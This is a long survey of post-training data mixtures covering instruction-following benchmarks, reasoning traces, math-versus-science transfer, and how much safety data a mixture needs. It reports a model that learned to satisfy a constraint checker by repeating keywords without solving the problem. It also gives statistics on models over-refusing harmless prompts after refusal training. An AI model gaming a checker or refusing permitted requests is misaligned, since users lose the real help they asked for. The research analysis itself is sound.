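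Some of this gain may come from overlap between the training and test constraints. Both lists ask for a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Both also ask for palindromes, one in the training version and at least ten in the test version. IFBench is therefore a weaker test of new constraints for a model trained on the extended list than for one trained only on IFEval's types.

The experiments also suggest that it is better to add new and combined constraints than more examples of IFEval's constraints. With the 29 new types already in training, adding more of IFEval's types helped on IFEval but made little difference on IFBench. Prompts with several constraints helped on both tests. Training with up to five or six per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval never uses more than three at once and IFBench never more than two. These results come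 from reinforcement learning, so they may not hold for SFT.

A model can also learn to satisfy the constraint checker while giving the user a worse answer. One trained model, given a word problem about the price of flowers and told to include certain keywords, repeated the keywords and gave no solution. The model from before this training did better when GPT-4.1 graded answers to the underlying requests and ignored the constraints. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after the training. A developer who adds instruction-following data should therefore track a chat score as well as IFEval.

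### Scores in 2026

IFEval no longer separates good models from one another. LLM Reference, an index of published scores, lists a score of 96.7% for Liquid AI's LFM3, which has only 1.7 billion parameters.

Scores on IFBench have also risen quickly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 highest at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 in reasoning mode and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. The top score is 14 points above o3's score in 2025, though the two testers may have run the models differently.

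Models have presumably improved at following constraints in general, but IFBench has become a weaker test of generalization. Its constraints and checking code have been public since 2025, and developers can generate practice examples from them, as Lambert and colleagues did from IFEval. Measuring how much of the gain is general would require a test with constraints that developers have not seen.

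Both tests also leave out much of what people ask for. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many real constraints can't be checked with a simple program, and that some of theirs may seem contrived. *LIFT* (2026) points out that IFBench's constraints apply to the answer as a whole, and introduces a benchmark that includes constraints on part of an answer and on the content. For example, a user who wants a short summary followed by a detailed explanation needs a model that can apply a length limit to the summary alone.

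### Does training on reasoning make it worse?

Several mixtures contain little instruction-following data and a lot of math, much of it with long reasoning traces. If training on these traces weakens a model's ability to follow constraints, having little instruction-following data becomes a bigger problem.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested this with MathIF, a set of 420 math problems with added constraints. The problems range from grade-school exercises to competition questions. There are 15 basic constraints, such as answering in Chinese or without commas, and each problem has one, two or three of them. For a problem with $n$ constraints, let $I_i$ be 1 if the answer meets constraint $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The two scores are

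$$\text{hard accuracy} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} I_i \qquad\qquad \text{soft accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i$$

An answer that meets two of three constraints gets 0 for hard accuracy and 0.67 for soft accuracy. Neither score depends on whether the math is right.

Qwen3-14B had the highest hard accuracy of the 23 reasoning models, at 50.7%. Size was a poor predictor of this score, since Qwen3-4B reached 44.1% and a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers reached 41.4%. The constraints also lowered math accuracy, from 71.2% to 54.1% for the 70B Llama, though by less than three points for Qwen3-32B.

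Fu and colleagues also trained some models themselves, because low scores alone don't show that reasoning training caused the problem. They used about 18,000 correct math solutions with traces for SFT and rewarded correct answers in reinforcement learning. The table gives hard accuracy.

| Starting model | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
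| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

Every score fell after SFT, but only the 7B general model clearly got worse. The other three got six to nine fewer of the 420 problems right, which could be chance. Their scores also had little room to fall, since none of them met all the constraints on more than a tenth of the problems before SFT.

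These runs used only math data. Like the math-only experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base, they show what can happen with no instruction-following data, not with a small share of it.

### Long traces

Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning traces weaken instruction following by separating the constraint from the answer. A request to avoid commas, for example, may be thousands of tokens back by the time the model starts its answer.

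Their simplest evidence is that answers with longer traces met fewer constraints. But the models wrote longer traces and met fewer constraints on hard problems, so difficulty could explain this. In a better test, the team kept the problems the same and made a small model continue reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when it would have stopped. Soft accuracy on the grade-school problems fell steadily as they added the word more often.

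Limiting the length during reinforcement learning had the opposite effect. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the same small model's hard accuracy rose from 17.1% to 19.0%, while its average on a set of math tests fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, hard accuracy fell to 14.3% and the math average rose to 39.8%. But the differences in hard accuracy are small, and the scores between these two limits don't fall steadily as the limit rises.

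The most persuasive experiment repeats the constraint at the end of the trace. Without any training, this raised the hard accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model was evidently able to meet many of the constraints it had missed. Distance may not be the only reason for the gain, since a reminder also gives the constraint more emphasis. The repetition also lowered the share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model still missed at least one constraint on about 40% of the problems, so distance can explain only part of the failure.

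### Evidence that reasoning can help

Pyatkin and colleagues found that reasoning can improve performance on unfamiliar constraints when training rewards models for meeting constraints. They applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to base models, which they prompted to reason first, and to instruction-tuned models.

| Model family | IFBench, base model with reasoning | IFBench, instruction-tuned model |
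|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| Olmo 2 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

The instruction-tuned Llama is Tülu 3. On IFEval, the order is reversed in all three families, by 1 to 4 points. Perhaps a reasoning trace lets a model plan for a constraint it has never practiced, while familiar constraints need no planning. But the comparison changes the starting model as well as the reasoning, so it can't establish that reasoning caused the difference. The Qwen model trained this way also scored only 15.3% on GSM8K, so it would make a poor assistant.

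Training on constraints doesn't seem to hurt math much either. The run that raised Tülu 3 to 92.2% on IFEval lowered its GSM8K score only from 84.3% to 83.2%. Fu and colleagues describe an inherent trade-off between reasoning and following instructions, but their training runs rewarded only correct math. A developer who trains on both may be able to avoid much of the loss.

Models also struggle to follow instructions about their reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025) tests whether models write their reasoning traces in a requested language, format or length. Among open models including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, the best followed the instructions in fewer than 25% of its traces, and results were worse on harder problems. IFEval and IFBench check only the answer, so a model can do well on both without being trained to follow instructions about its reasoning.

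## Can math data stand in for missing science data?

Math data can partly replace science data. On GPQA, the usual test, models trained on math with long reasoning traces often score about as well as models trained on science. Models seem to learn mainly a way of reasoning from the math data, since math solutions teach very little chemistry. But science data did clearly better in two experiments that started from base models. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, which measure only part of what science requires.

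### What science asks for beyond math

Anyone solving the problem about burning 10 grams of methane has to keep track of units as well as know the reaction. Someone who skips the conversion to moles and assumes equal masses gets 10 grams of carbon dioxide instead of 27.5. The solution also depends on a model of the situation, which assumes that the methane burns completely. With too little oxygen, some of the carbon would become carbon monoxide or soot, and the correct answer would be lower.

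Research questions also require reading evidence. *WildSci* (Liu, Nathani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of explaining an observed decline in the number of species. The solver has to interpret the data, think of possible mechanisms and judge which explanation is plausible. Competition math offers little practice at this because the problem normally states everything the solver needs.

### Why open science data were scarce

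Many science answers are hard for a program to check, because it can easily compare two numbers but needs a judge to compare two explanations. For *NaturalReasoning*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 2.8 million questions in many subjects from web documents. They found reference answers for 82% of the questions, but only 31% of the questions have an answer shorter than ten words.

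Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by turning material from *Nature Communications* papers into 56,000 multiple-choice questions. A program can then grade each answer just by checking which option the model chose, which makes reinforcement learning possible. But the model no longer has to come up with the explanation itself.

Checking answers seems to matter less for SFT. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tried several ways of removing bad answers, and none clearly beat keeping every answer. *Logics-STEM* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that removing incorrect answers made its model worse. Hard-to-check answers are therefore mainly an obstacle to reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on the check.

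Textbooks are a source of reliable answers, but copyright restricts their use, and most of their pages contain no problems. In *MegaScience*, Fan, Wang and Liu (2025) collected 12,800 university-level books from the web, excluding those whose metadata marked them as restricted. They split the books into passages and had a language model extract question-answer pairs. About 63% of the math passages contained such pairs, compared with 4% to 11% in the other subjects.

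As a result, math books were 12% of the collection but supplied 65% of the 652,000 questions in the finished dataset, TextbookReasoning. Physics supplied 6% and chemistry 5%, so a developer who adds this dataset for its science is mostly adding university-level math.

### Math-trained and science-trained models

Five experiments compare training on math data with training on science data fairly directly. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples from one source at a time. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions. Their science score averages GPQA Diamond and JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on either OpenMathInstruct 2 or their own mixed-subject questions.

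The other three used reinforcement learning. *When Domains Interact* (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Base, and *Falcon-H1R* (2026) from a model that had already undergone SFT. Xu and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had fine-tuned on math and other STEM data. They collected test questions that this model got wrong, retrieved related documents, and generated new training problems from those documents. One version used errors on GPQA-type science questions, and the other errors on math tests.

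| Experiment | Starting model | Test | Trained on math | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPQA Diamond and JEEBench | 46.6 | 45.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B base | GPQA | 27.2 | 31.8 |
| *When Domains Interact* | Qwen3-4B-Base | GPQA, points gained | about +9 | about +27 |
| *Falcon-H1R* | Fine-tuned reasoning model | GPQA Diamond | 61.3 | 60.9 |
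| Xu and colleagues | Fine-tuned reasoning model | GPQA Diamond | 72.7 | 73.9 |

The first row shows the best source of each kind. The second row is for 1.5 million examples, and its "science" data include math and other subjects.

Three of the five results are close to ties. Each GPQA Diamond question is worth half a point, so the second-to-last gap is one question and the last is two or three. Xu and colleagues' baseline scored 73.2, which falls between the scores of their two versions, and each version was trained on problems derived from errors on the tests in its own column of the results. *Falcon-H1R* also used a language model to grade the science answers, and suggests that poor grading or narrow coverage may have limited the science run's performance.

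In the experiment by Guha and colleagues, math and science tie for typical sources as well as the best ones. The median math source scored 39.9 and the median science source 37.0. JEEBench includes math questions, which gives math training an advantage, but the source mattered far more than the subject. Science sources ranged from 21.1, for a set of biology questions, to 45.3, for questions extracted from organic chemistry textbooks.

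Science data clearly beat math data in the two experiments that started from base models. The three models in the near ties had already been instruction-tuned. Perhaps a base model still has to learn how to answer a science question at all, and math data is poor training for this. But the pattern could be a coincidence, since there are only five experiments and they differ in many other ways.

The best evidence against transfer comes from MMLU-Pro, a larger test that Yuan and colleagues also used. It is a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions.

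| Training examples | MMLU-Pro, math data | MMLU-Pro, mixed subjects | GPQA, math data | GPQA, mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 32.2 | 43.5 | 25.6 | 26.6 |
| 1.5 million | 34.3 | 45.4 | 27.2 | 31.8 |
| 2.8 million | 32.0 | 46.7 | 26.5 | 30.1 |

The MMLU-Pro score did not change with more than five times as much math. The GPQA scores are less informative because random guessing scores 25%. However, Llama 3.1 405B wrote the math solutions and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the others, and neither produces the long reasoning traces that Guha and colleagues used. All the math problems also derive from GSM8K and MATH, so the set is narrow even for math. MMLU-Pro covers law and history as well as science. The result shows that this math collection was a poor substitute for broad data, but math with long traces might do better.

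### Knowledge, format or longer reasoning

Science training could raise a score by teaching the model new facts, giving it practice with the question format, or teaching it to reason at greater length. New facts should help most in the subjects the data cover, whatever the format of the test. Format practice should help early in training and across all subjects, but only on tests with the same format. Longer reasoning should help even if the training problems are not about science.

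The evidence for longer reasoning is the strongest. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 examples with traces averaging about 11,600 tokens and removed the parts where the model reconsiders its work, which left about 330 tokens per trace. The model scored 31.5% on GPQA Diamond when trained on the shortened traces and 45.6% when trained on the full ones. Both versions used the same questions, so practice with them can't explain the difference. But cutting this much also removes facts and useful steps, so length may not be the only cause.

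In another of their experiments, QwQ-32B generated the math solutions instead of DeepSeek-R1. The average science score rose from 46.7 to 53.2, though the training data contained no science questions in either case. QwQ's way of reasoning seems to suit science problems too, since the gain is unlikely to come from new scientific facts. The same change for code solutions didn't help, with science scores of 44.6 and 46.5, so using a better solution generator in one subject doesn't always improve scores in another.

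*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction and found something similar, using distillation in which a teacher model scores the student's own answers. Training on science or code prompts generally improved the student's math, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the prompts. The student could learn some of the teacher's mathematical ability even from instruction-following prompts.

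A shared method may also matter more than a shared topic. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) varied method and topic separately within math. Training on problems solved by the same method beat training on problems about the same topic in all 40 comparisons. If this extends to science, which the experiment did not test, math should help most with physics problems that use familiar methods and least with questions that depend on recall.

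Longer solutions aren't always better, though. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 200,000 examples chosen only for their long solutions, and the model scored 46.9% on GPQA Diamond. When they instead trained it on a sample of the same size that favored long solutions but kept some shorter ones, it scored 49.9%.

The effect of practicing the answer format is easiest to see in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on their multiple-choice questions. The model's MMLU-Pro score rose from 31.5% to 42.5%, and its score on a version of GPQA Diamond with rearranged options rose from 24.0% to 29.0%. In a run on a related subset of the questions, MMLU-Pro scores jumped within the first 100 training steps, probably because the model was learning to answer in the expected format.

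After that, scores in chemistry, physics and engineering kept rising, while law, history and philosophy scores rose more slowly and fluctuated. The dataset covers the first group much better than the second. Format practice alone would not produce this difference, so the later gains probably reflect subject-specific knowledge or reasoning. But physics and engineering also involve more calculation than law, so general practice at reasoning may help them more.

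Fan and colleagues also emphasize format. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on TextbookReasoning and on Nemotron-Science, the science part of the Llama-Nemotron data. Before training, they removed 164,000 Nemotron questions that a language model flagged as paraphrases of test questions.

| Test | Type of question | Nemotron-Science | TextbookReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | 62.9 | 55.5 |
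| MedQA (medicine) | Multiple choice | 65.3 | 55.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | 29.3 | 34.3 |
| SciBench | Calculation, with units | 23.4 | 44.1 |
| OlympicArena | Calculation, with units | 29.1 | 34.4 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 80.8 | 89.8 |

They attribute the pattern to the many multiple-choice questions in Nemotron-Science. This explanation fits most of the table, but not GPQA Diamond, where the multiple-choice data did worse. TextbookReasoning is also two thirds math, which could explain its large lead on SciBench. It also leads by nine points on GSM8K, which has no science in it. The experiment changed both the format and the amount of math, so it can't separate their effects. The results may even be evidence that math helps with scientific calculation.

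A change in answering style can also look like transfer from math. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) trained ten models only on math, using an answering style called post-reasoning. Eight improved on GPQA, by up to five points. But across GPQA and two other tests, the trained models beat models prompted to use the same style in only 18 of 30 comparisons. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the style and would have appeared with training on other subjects.

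There is little direct evidence that new facts matter. The clearest practical case is Llama-Nemotron Nano, whose GPQA score improved because of extra chemistry data, but Nvidia did not report whether the model had learned new facts or become better at using facts it had already learned.

### Adding science to a mixture

Developers can usually include both math and science data in a mixture. Guha and colleagues tested whether gains from another subject persist once a mixture includes science, but the other subject was code, not math. They trained on one science dataset and two code datasets, separately and in pairs. Each dataset had about 31,000 examples, and the two code datasets had very different effects on GPQA.

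| Training data | GPQA Diamond | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 48.8 | 48.7 |
| Better code set | 47.3 | 46.6 |
| Weaker code set | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Science and better code set | 52.7 | 50.4 |
| Science and weaker code set | 52.7 | 51.1 |

Adding science data to the mixture removed the difference between the two code sets on GPQA. Guha and colleagues conclude that it also removes the gains from transfer, but both combinations still beat science alone by four points, or about eight questions. Some of that lead could come from having twice as much data. If math behaves like code, the choice of math data matters much less for GPQA once the mixture includes a modest amount of science.

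The full OpenThoughts3 dataset has 850,000 math examples, 250,000 code examples and 100,000 science examples. The same starting model, trained on all of it, scored 53.7% on GPQA Diamond, just one point higher than with the small combinations of science and code. On JEEBench it scored 72.4%, more than 20 points higher. QwQ wrote the solutions for the full dataset, so the amount of data isn't the only difference. Still, the contrast suggests that a lot of math helps with exam problems that require calculation, while improving on GPQA soon takes something other than more math.

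Logics-STEM has far more science data. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1.05 million math examples and 1.14 million from other STEM subjects. It scored 72.7% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 62.0% for Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B. They did not train a version on math alone, so the gain could come from the science data, the teacher model or the amount of data.

Science data can't simply replace math either. Fan and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on MegaScience, a broader collection of 1.25 million examples. The resulting model averaged 34.0 on general science tests, compared with 24.4 for Meta's instruction-tuned version. On math tests, however, it averaged only 53.3, compared with 61.5 for Meta's version. The benefit also depended on model size. MegaScience versions of Qwen3 beat Alibaba's versions on the general science tests by 4.5 points at 14 billion parameters, but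 fell slightly behind at 1.7 billion.

For a reasoning model that has already had extensive SFT, the 2026 results give little reason to expect additional science data to raise GPQA scores much more than math data would. The case for including science data is much stronger when starting from a base model. Neither conclusion extends to how well a model can explain an unexpected experimental result in its own words, because GPQA is multiple-choice.

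## How much safety data does a mixture need, and what does it cost?

A model can learn to refuse harmful requests from very few examples. About a hundred made a clear difference in one experiment. In another, a training stage of about 3,500 examples took a small model from refusing almost no harmful requests to refusing 97% of them. Keeping the model from also refusing harmless requests is harder, and depends at least as much on the harmless examples in the mixture as on the number of refusals. Tülu 3's safety data did little or no harm to the model's other skills. Some reasoning models lose much of their reasoning ability in a separate round of safety training, but how much they lose depends heavily on the form of the safety answers.

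### What counts as safety data

Lambert and colleagues built Tülu 3's safety data from about 111,000 prompts, taking 50,000 each from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix and 10,983 from CoCoNot. The first two datasets contain both harmful and harmless prompts. Some are direct requests, and others are adversarial, meaning they disguise what the user wants.

The harmless prompts matter because a model can learn the wrong rule from refusals alone. If every training prompt containing "blow up" gets a refusal, the model may refuse to explain how to blow up a photo to poster size. Adding harmless prompts that contain the same phrase, paired with helpful answers, teaches it to respond to the whole request.

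CoCoNot mostly covers requests that a model should not simply carry out, for reasons other than danger. Besides unsafe requests, it includes requests that are incomplete (summarizing a file the user hasn't attached), unsupported (asking a text-only model to edit a recording), indeterminate (a question with no settled answer) and humanizing (asking the model about its childhood). It also has contrastive prompts, which resemble these requests but should be answered. Lambert and colleagues found that adding contrastive prompts helped prevent over-refusal.

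### Is safety data "orthogonal" to the rest?

Lambert and colleagues call their safety data generally orthogonal to their other datasets, meaning that it affects safety scores and little else. They base this on another of the removal experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Full mixture | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 84.5 |
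| HumanEval+ | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| DROP | 61.3 | 59.4 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 45.5 |

Removing the safety data lowers the other 11 scores by 0.6 points on average, so the data doesn't seem to hurt them overall. Math improves by about a point and coding falls by nearly two, but single scores vary enough between runs that neither change means much.

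This is good evidence that Tülu 3's safety data did no serious harm to the 8B model. It doesn't show that safety data is harmless in general, because the experiment compares only one small share, less than 5% of the tokens, with no safety data. A mixture with three times as much safety data, or with long reasoning before each refusal, could behave differently.

The safety score has a more serious weakness, which is that four of the six tests it averages only reward refusals. The other two, XSTest and a test from WildJailbreak, also check whether the model answers harmless prompts. A model that refused every request would score 100% on the first four and 44% on XSTest. On the WildJailbreak test it would score 50% if the harmful and harmless sets count equally, or 90% if every prompt counts equally. Its average would be 82% or 89%, well above the 74.7% of the model without safety data. A good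 deal of an 18-point gain on this score could therefore come from over-refusal.

The full model's results on the separate tests suggest that the problem is small. It scores 98.4% on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, compared with 82.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. XSTest is the only one of the six tests on which it scores lower than Meta's model, with 90.4% compared with 92.7%, a difference of about ten prompts.

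Some of the gain may also come from training on data that resembles the tests, since WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix each supplied both training data and a test. An unseen test revealed this kind of problem for instruction following, but Lambert and colleagues had no unseen test for safety.

### How many refusals are too many?

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that a small set of safety examples made open models much safer, but too many led them to refuse harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites it for the rule of thumb that refusals need to make up only about 5% of the training data for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

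In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tested that share and several larger ones on five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Their test set is much larger than most, with 10,823 harmless prompts and 1,254 harmful ones. They first trained the models on refusals alone. Three of the models refused more than 80% of the harmless prompts after 10 training steps, or 320 examples, and the other two did so after 30 steps.

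The collapse is probably this fast because a standard refusal is easy to learn. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained one model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal and another to answer them with a fixed, unrelated sentence. Both models learned their sentence almost perfectly within about 100 steps. A model can produce a fixed reply while making little use of the request, so it needs other examples to learn when the reply is wrong.

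Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers restored much of the models' selectivity. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused, and the second is the percentage of harmful prompts that it refused.

| Model | Before training | 20% refusals | 5% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 25.8 / 94.7 | 17.7 / 92.4 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 13.3 / 86.8 | 8.6 / 79.0 |
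| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 34.9 / 96.2 | 26.1 / 93.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 32.4 / 95.8 | 22.6 / 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 27.8 / 95.8 | 18.8 / 92.0 |

The 5% rule holds fairly well for refusing harmful prompts, since four of the five models refuse more than 90% of them. But Llama and the two Qwen models also refuse more than twice as many harmless prompts as they did before training. Fanar improves on both measures, but at 5% it still answers about a fifth of the harmful prompts. Zbib and colleagues set a target of refusing 90% of harmful prompts, then looked for the mixture that led each model to refuse the fewest harmless ones. They chose a mixture with 20% refusals for Fanar and 5% for the others. Raising the target to 95% would increase refusals of harmless prompts by another 8 to 23 points in the four models that could reach it.

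These differences partly reflect the amount of training, which has a large effect and which Zbib and colleagues did not equalize across mixtures. With 30% refusals, ALLaM refused 39.9% of harmless prompts after 50 steps and 19.5% after 200. Chance also matters. Zbib and colleagues made four versions of the 20% mixture that differed only in the order of examples in the file, which the training software reshuffled anyway. Across these runs, ALLaM refused between 12.2% and 23.2% of harmless prompts, a wider gap than the table shows between the 20% and 5% mixtures. The effect of the share is clearer for Llama and the Qwen models, because every version with 5% refusals led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts than every version with 20%.

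A refusal rate is also only a rough measure of safety. Two people checked a sample by hand and found 44 responses to harmful prompts that were not effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, and the rest included partial refusals, confused replies and safe suggestions.

### Adding harmless examples

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, tried to add refusals to a Brazilian Portuguese model of 1.72 billion parameters without causing over-refusal, by adding harmless data at the same time. After its main round of SFT, on 291,223 examples, the model refused only 1% to 3% of harmful requests. They then added a short safety stage that combined refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and general instruction data.

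General data made up about half of the examples in an earlier version of this stage. The team then added many more refusals but kept the amount of general data the same, so general data's share fell to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled. The table shows this version (v2) and the two that followed. The tests had only 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts.

| Version | Refusals | Helpful answers | General data | Harmful refused (of 16) | Harmless refused (of 34) |
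|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 16 | 17 |
| v3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 14 | 8 |
| v4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 15 | 4 |

The model was wrongly refusing some requests, such as requests for advice on helping a friend in crisis, so for v4 the team added more helpful answers, partly by repeating examples about crises.

Menezes and colleagues then kept the refusals and helpful answers from v4 and varied the share of general data from 10% to 60%. The model refused all 16 harmful prompts when the share was 30% or less, and 14 or 15 of them above that. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 11 of 34 at a 10% share to 2 at 50%, then rose to 4 at 60%. The team recommends a share of about 40%. The fall is large enough to take seriously, but the rise at 60% is only two prompts, and the team trained one model for each share.

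The experiment does not isolate the effect of the share of general data, because the only way to raise that share was to add data. Across the scan, the training stage grew from about 2,000 examples to 4,500, while refusals fell from three quarters of the examples to one third. Either more general data or a smaller share of refusals could explain the improvement.

Comparing the scan with v2 suggests that the choice of harmless examples matters too. The model at the 10% end of the scan was trained on about as many refusals and general examples as v2, but on 280 helpful answers instead of 145. It refused 11 harmless prompts, compared with 17 for v2. The test is small, so this is only a hint, but targeted examples seem to be more efficient than general ones.

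The final model's results are more reliable because Menezes and colleagues tested it on 218 harmful and 184 harmless prompts. It refused 97.2% of the harmful prompts and 9.2% of the harmless ones. The safety stage barely changed its scores on exams and text classification, but its score on a Portuguese version of IFEval fell from 27.8% to 22.2%. This model did not need much safety data, since the 1,539 training refusals equalled only about 0.5% of the number of examples in the main SFT round. But they made up 44% of the data in a separate final stage, and they might have had much less effect if they had been scattered through the main mixture.

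Two other experiments added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and ended up with about equal numbers of each. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) combined 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 examples against over-refusal, and got the best balance with 1,200 of each. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters only on adversarial harmful prompts made them safer but also more likely to refuse harmless ones. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts in the same adversarial style recovered much of the lost helpfulness, but the attack success rate rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. The smaller model still refused more harmless prompts than the larger one.

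In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), adding more general instruction data to a safety set better preserved the model's other abilities but reduced the gain in safety. The experiments combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones, so the safety share ranged from a half to a sixth. The paper's preferred solution is to keep the mixture as it is and train with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It reports that this preserves general performance.

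### When more safety data stops helping

Harmless fine-tuning data, including math, can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so developers often mix in some safety examples. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on each of seven tasks, such as math, coding and translation, with about 7,000 to 10,000 examples per task. They then repeated the training with 1% safety data, about 70 to 100 examples chosen at random from one of two public collections. The table gives the average percentage of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer.

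| Model | No safety data | 1% from Aegis | 1% from BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 7.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1 | 13.8 | 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8 | 37.8 | 88.3 |

The last two columns have the same share of safety data, but Aegis made every model safer and BeaverTails made every model less safe. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues blame noisy, low-quality examples in BeaverTails. A developer who counted both datasets as "safety" would have no reason to expect opposite results. The safety data had little effect on task performance. Llama's GSM8K score was 66.2% both without safety data and with Aegis, and 65.8% with BeaverTails.

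The team also varied the share of safety data in training on GSM8K. With randomly chosen BeaverTails examples, more safety data made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis data made them much safer, but adding more sometimes made them less safe again. The team suggests, without having tested it directly, that the examples cover too few kinds of risk, so the model overfits to those kinds. Over-refusal on XSTest generally rose as safety improved, so extra safety data can increase over-refusal even when it brings no further benefit.

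The experiments on Arabic show more directly how narrow coverage limits safety training. Zbib and colleagues trained five models on refusals in standard Arabic, then tested them on Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. After training, Qwen2.5 7B refused 43.3% of harmful Arabizi prompts, up from 30.0%, but it refused 92.4% of harmful prompts in the main test, which is mostly in standard Arabic. None of the five models reached 90% in Arabizi. Adding a few hundred Arabizi refusals to the training data would probably help people who write in Arabizi more than adding further refusals in standard Arabic, though nobody tested this.

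The wording of the answers also matters. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues compared the original answers in several safety datasets with new ones that explain why the request is harmful and suggest an alternative. On a test of harmful requests, the new answers reduced the rate of harmful responses from 46.5% to 28.8% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 18.3% to 10.5% for Mistral 7B. For a third dataset, the rate fell only from 37.7% to 35.1%. Developers can therefore sometimes make a model safer by rewriting answers, without adding prompts.

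### Balanced and one-sided mixtures

The cleanest comparison of safety shares is in *Safety Mid-Training*, by Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned base models of three sizes on about 10,000 examples, which were all general, half general and half safety, or all safety. All the answers included reasoning, written either by the model itself or by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, and the second is the average score on seven tests of general ability, with up to 300 questions from each.

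| Model | Author of the reasoning | General only | Half and half | Safety only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | The model itself | 26.3 / 51.1 | 17.2 / 52.0 | 18.7 / 51.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.3 / 59.1 | 17.2 / 60.0 | 8.0 / 62.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | The model itself | 13.6 / 59.4 | 10.8 / 65.6 | 9.9 / 66.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.1 / 67.8 | 22.8 / 68.1 | 26.8 / 71.0 |
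| Qwen3 8B | The model itself | 11.6 / 70.7 | 12.6 / 73.6 | 9.2 / 72.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4 / 77.6 | 10.5 / 78.3 | 7.0 / 77.6 |

Replacing half of the general data with safety data made the model safer in five of the six rows, and replacing the other half as well helped in only four. More surprisingly, models trained only on safety data never had lower general ability than those trained only on general data. Perhaps a base model mainly learns from 10,000 examples to reason before it answers, and it learns this just as well from safety examples that include reasoning. But the general tests contain ordinary questions, so a model can do well on them and still refuse many harmless requests that look risky.

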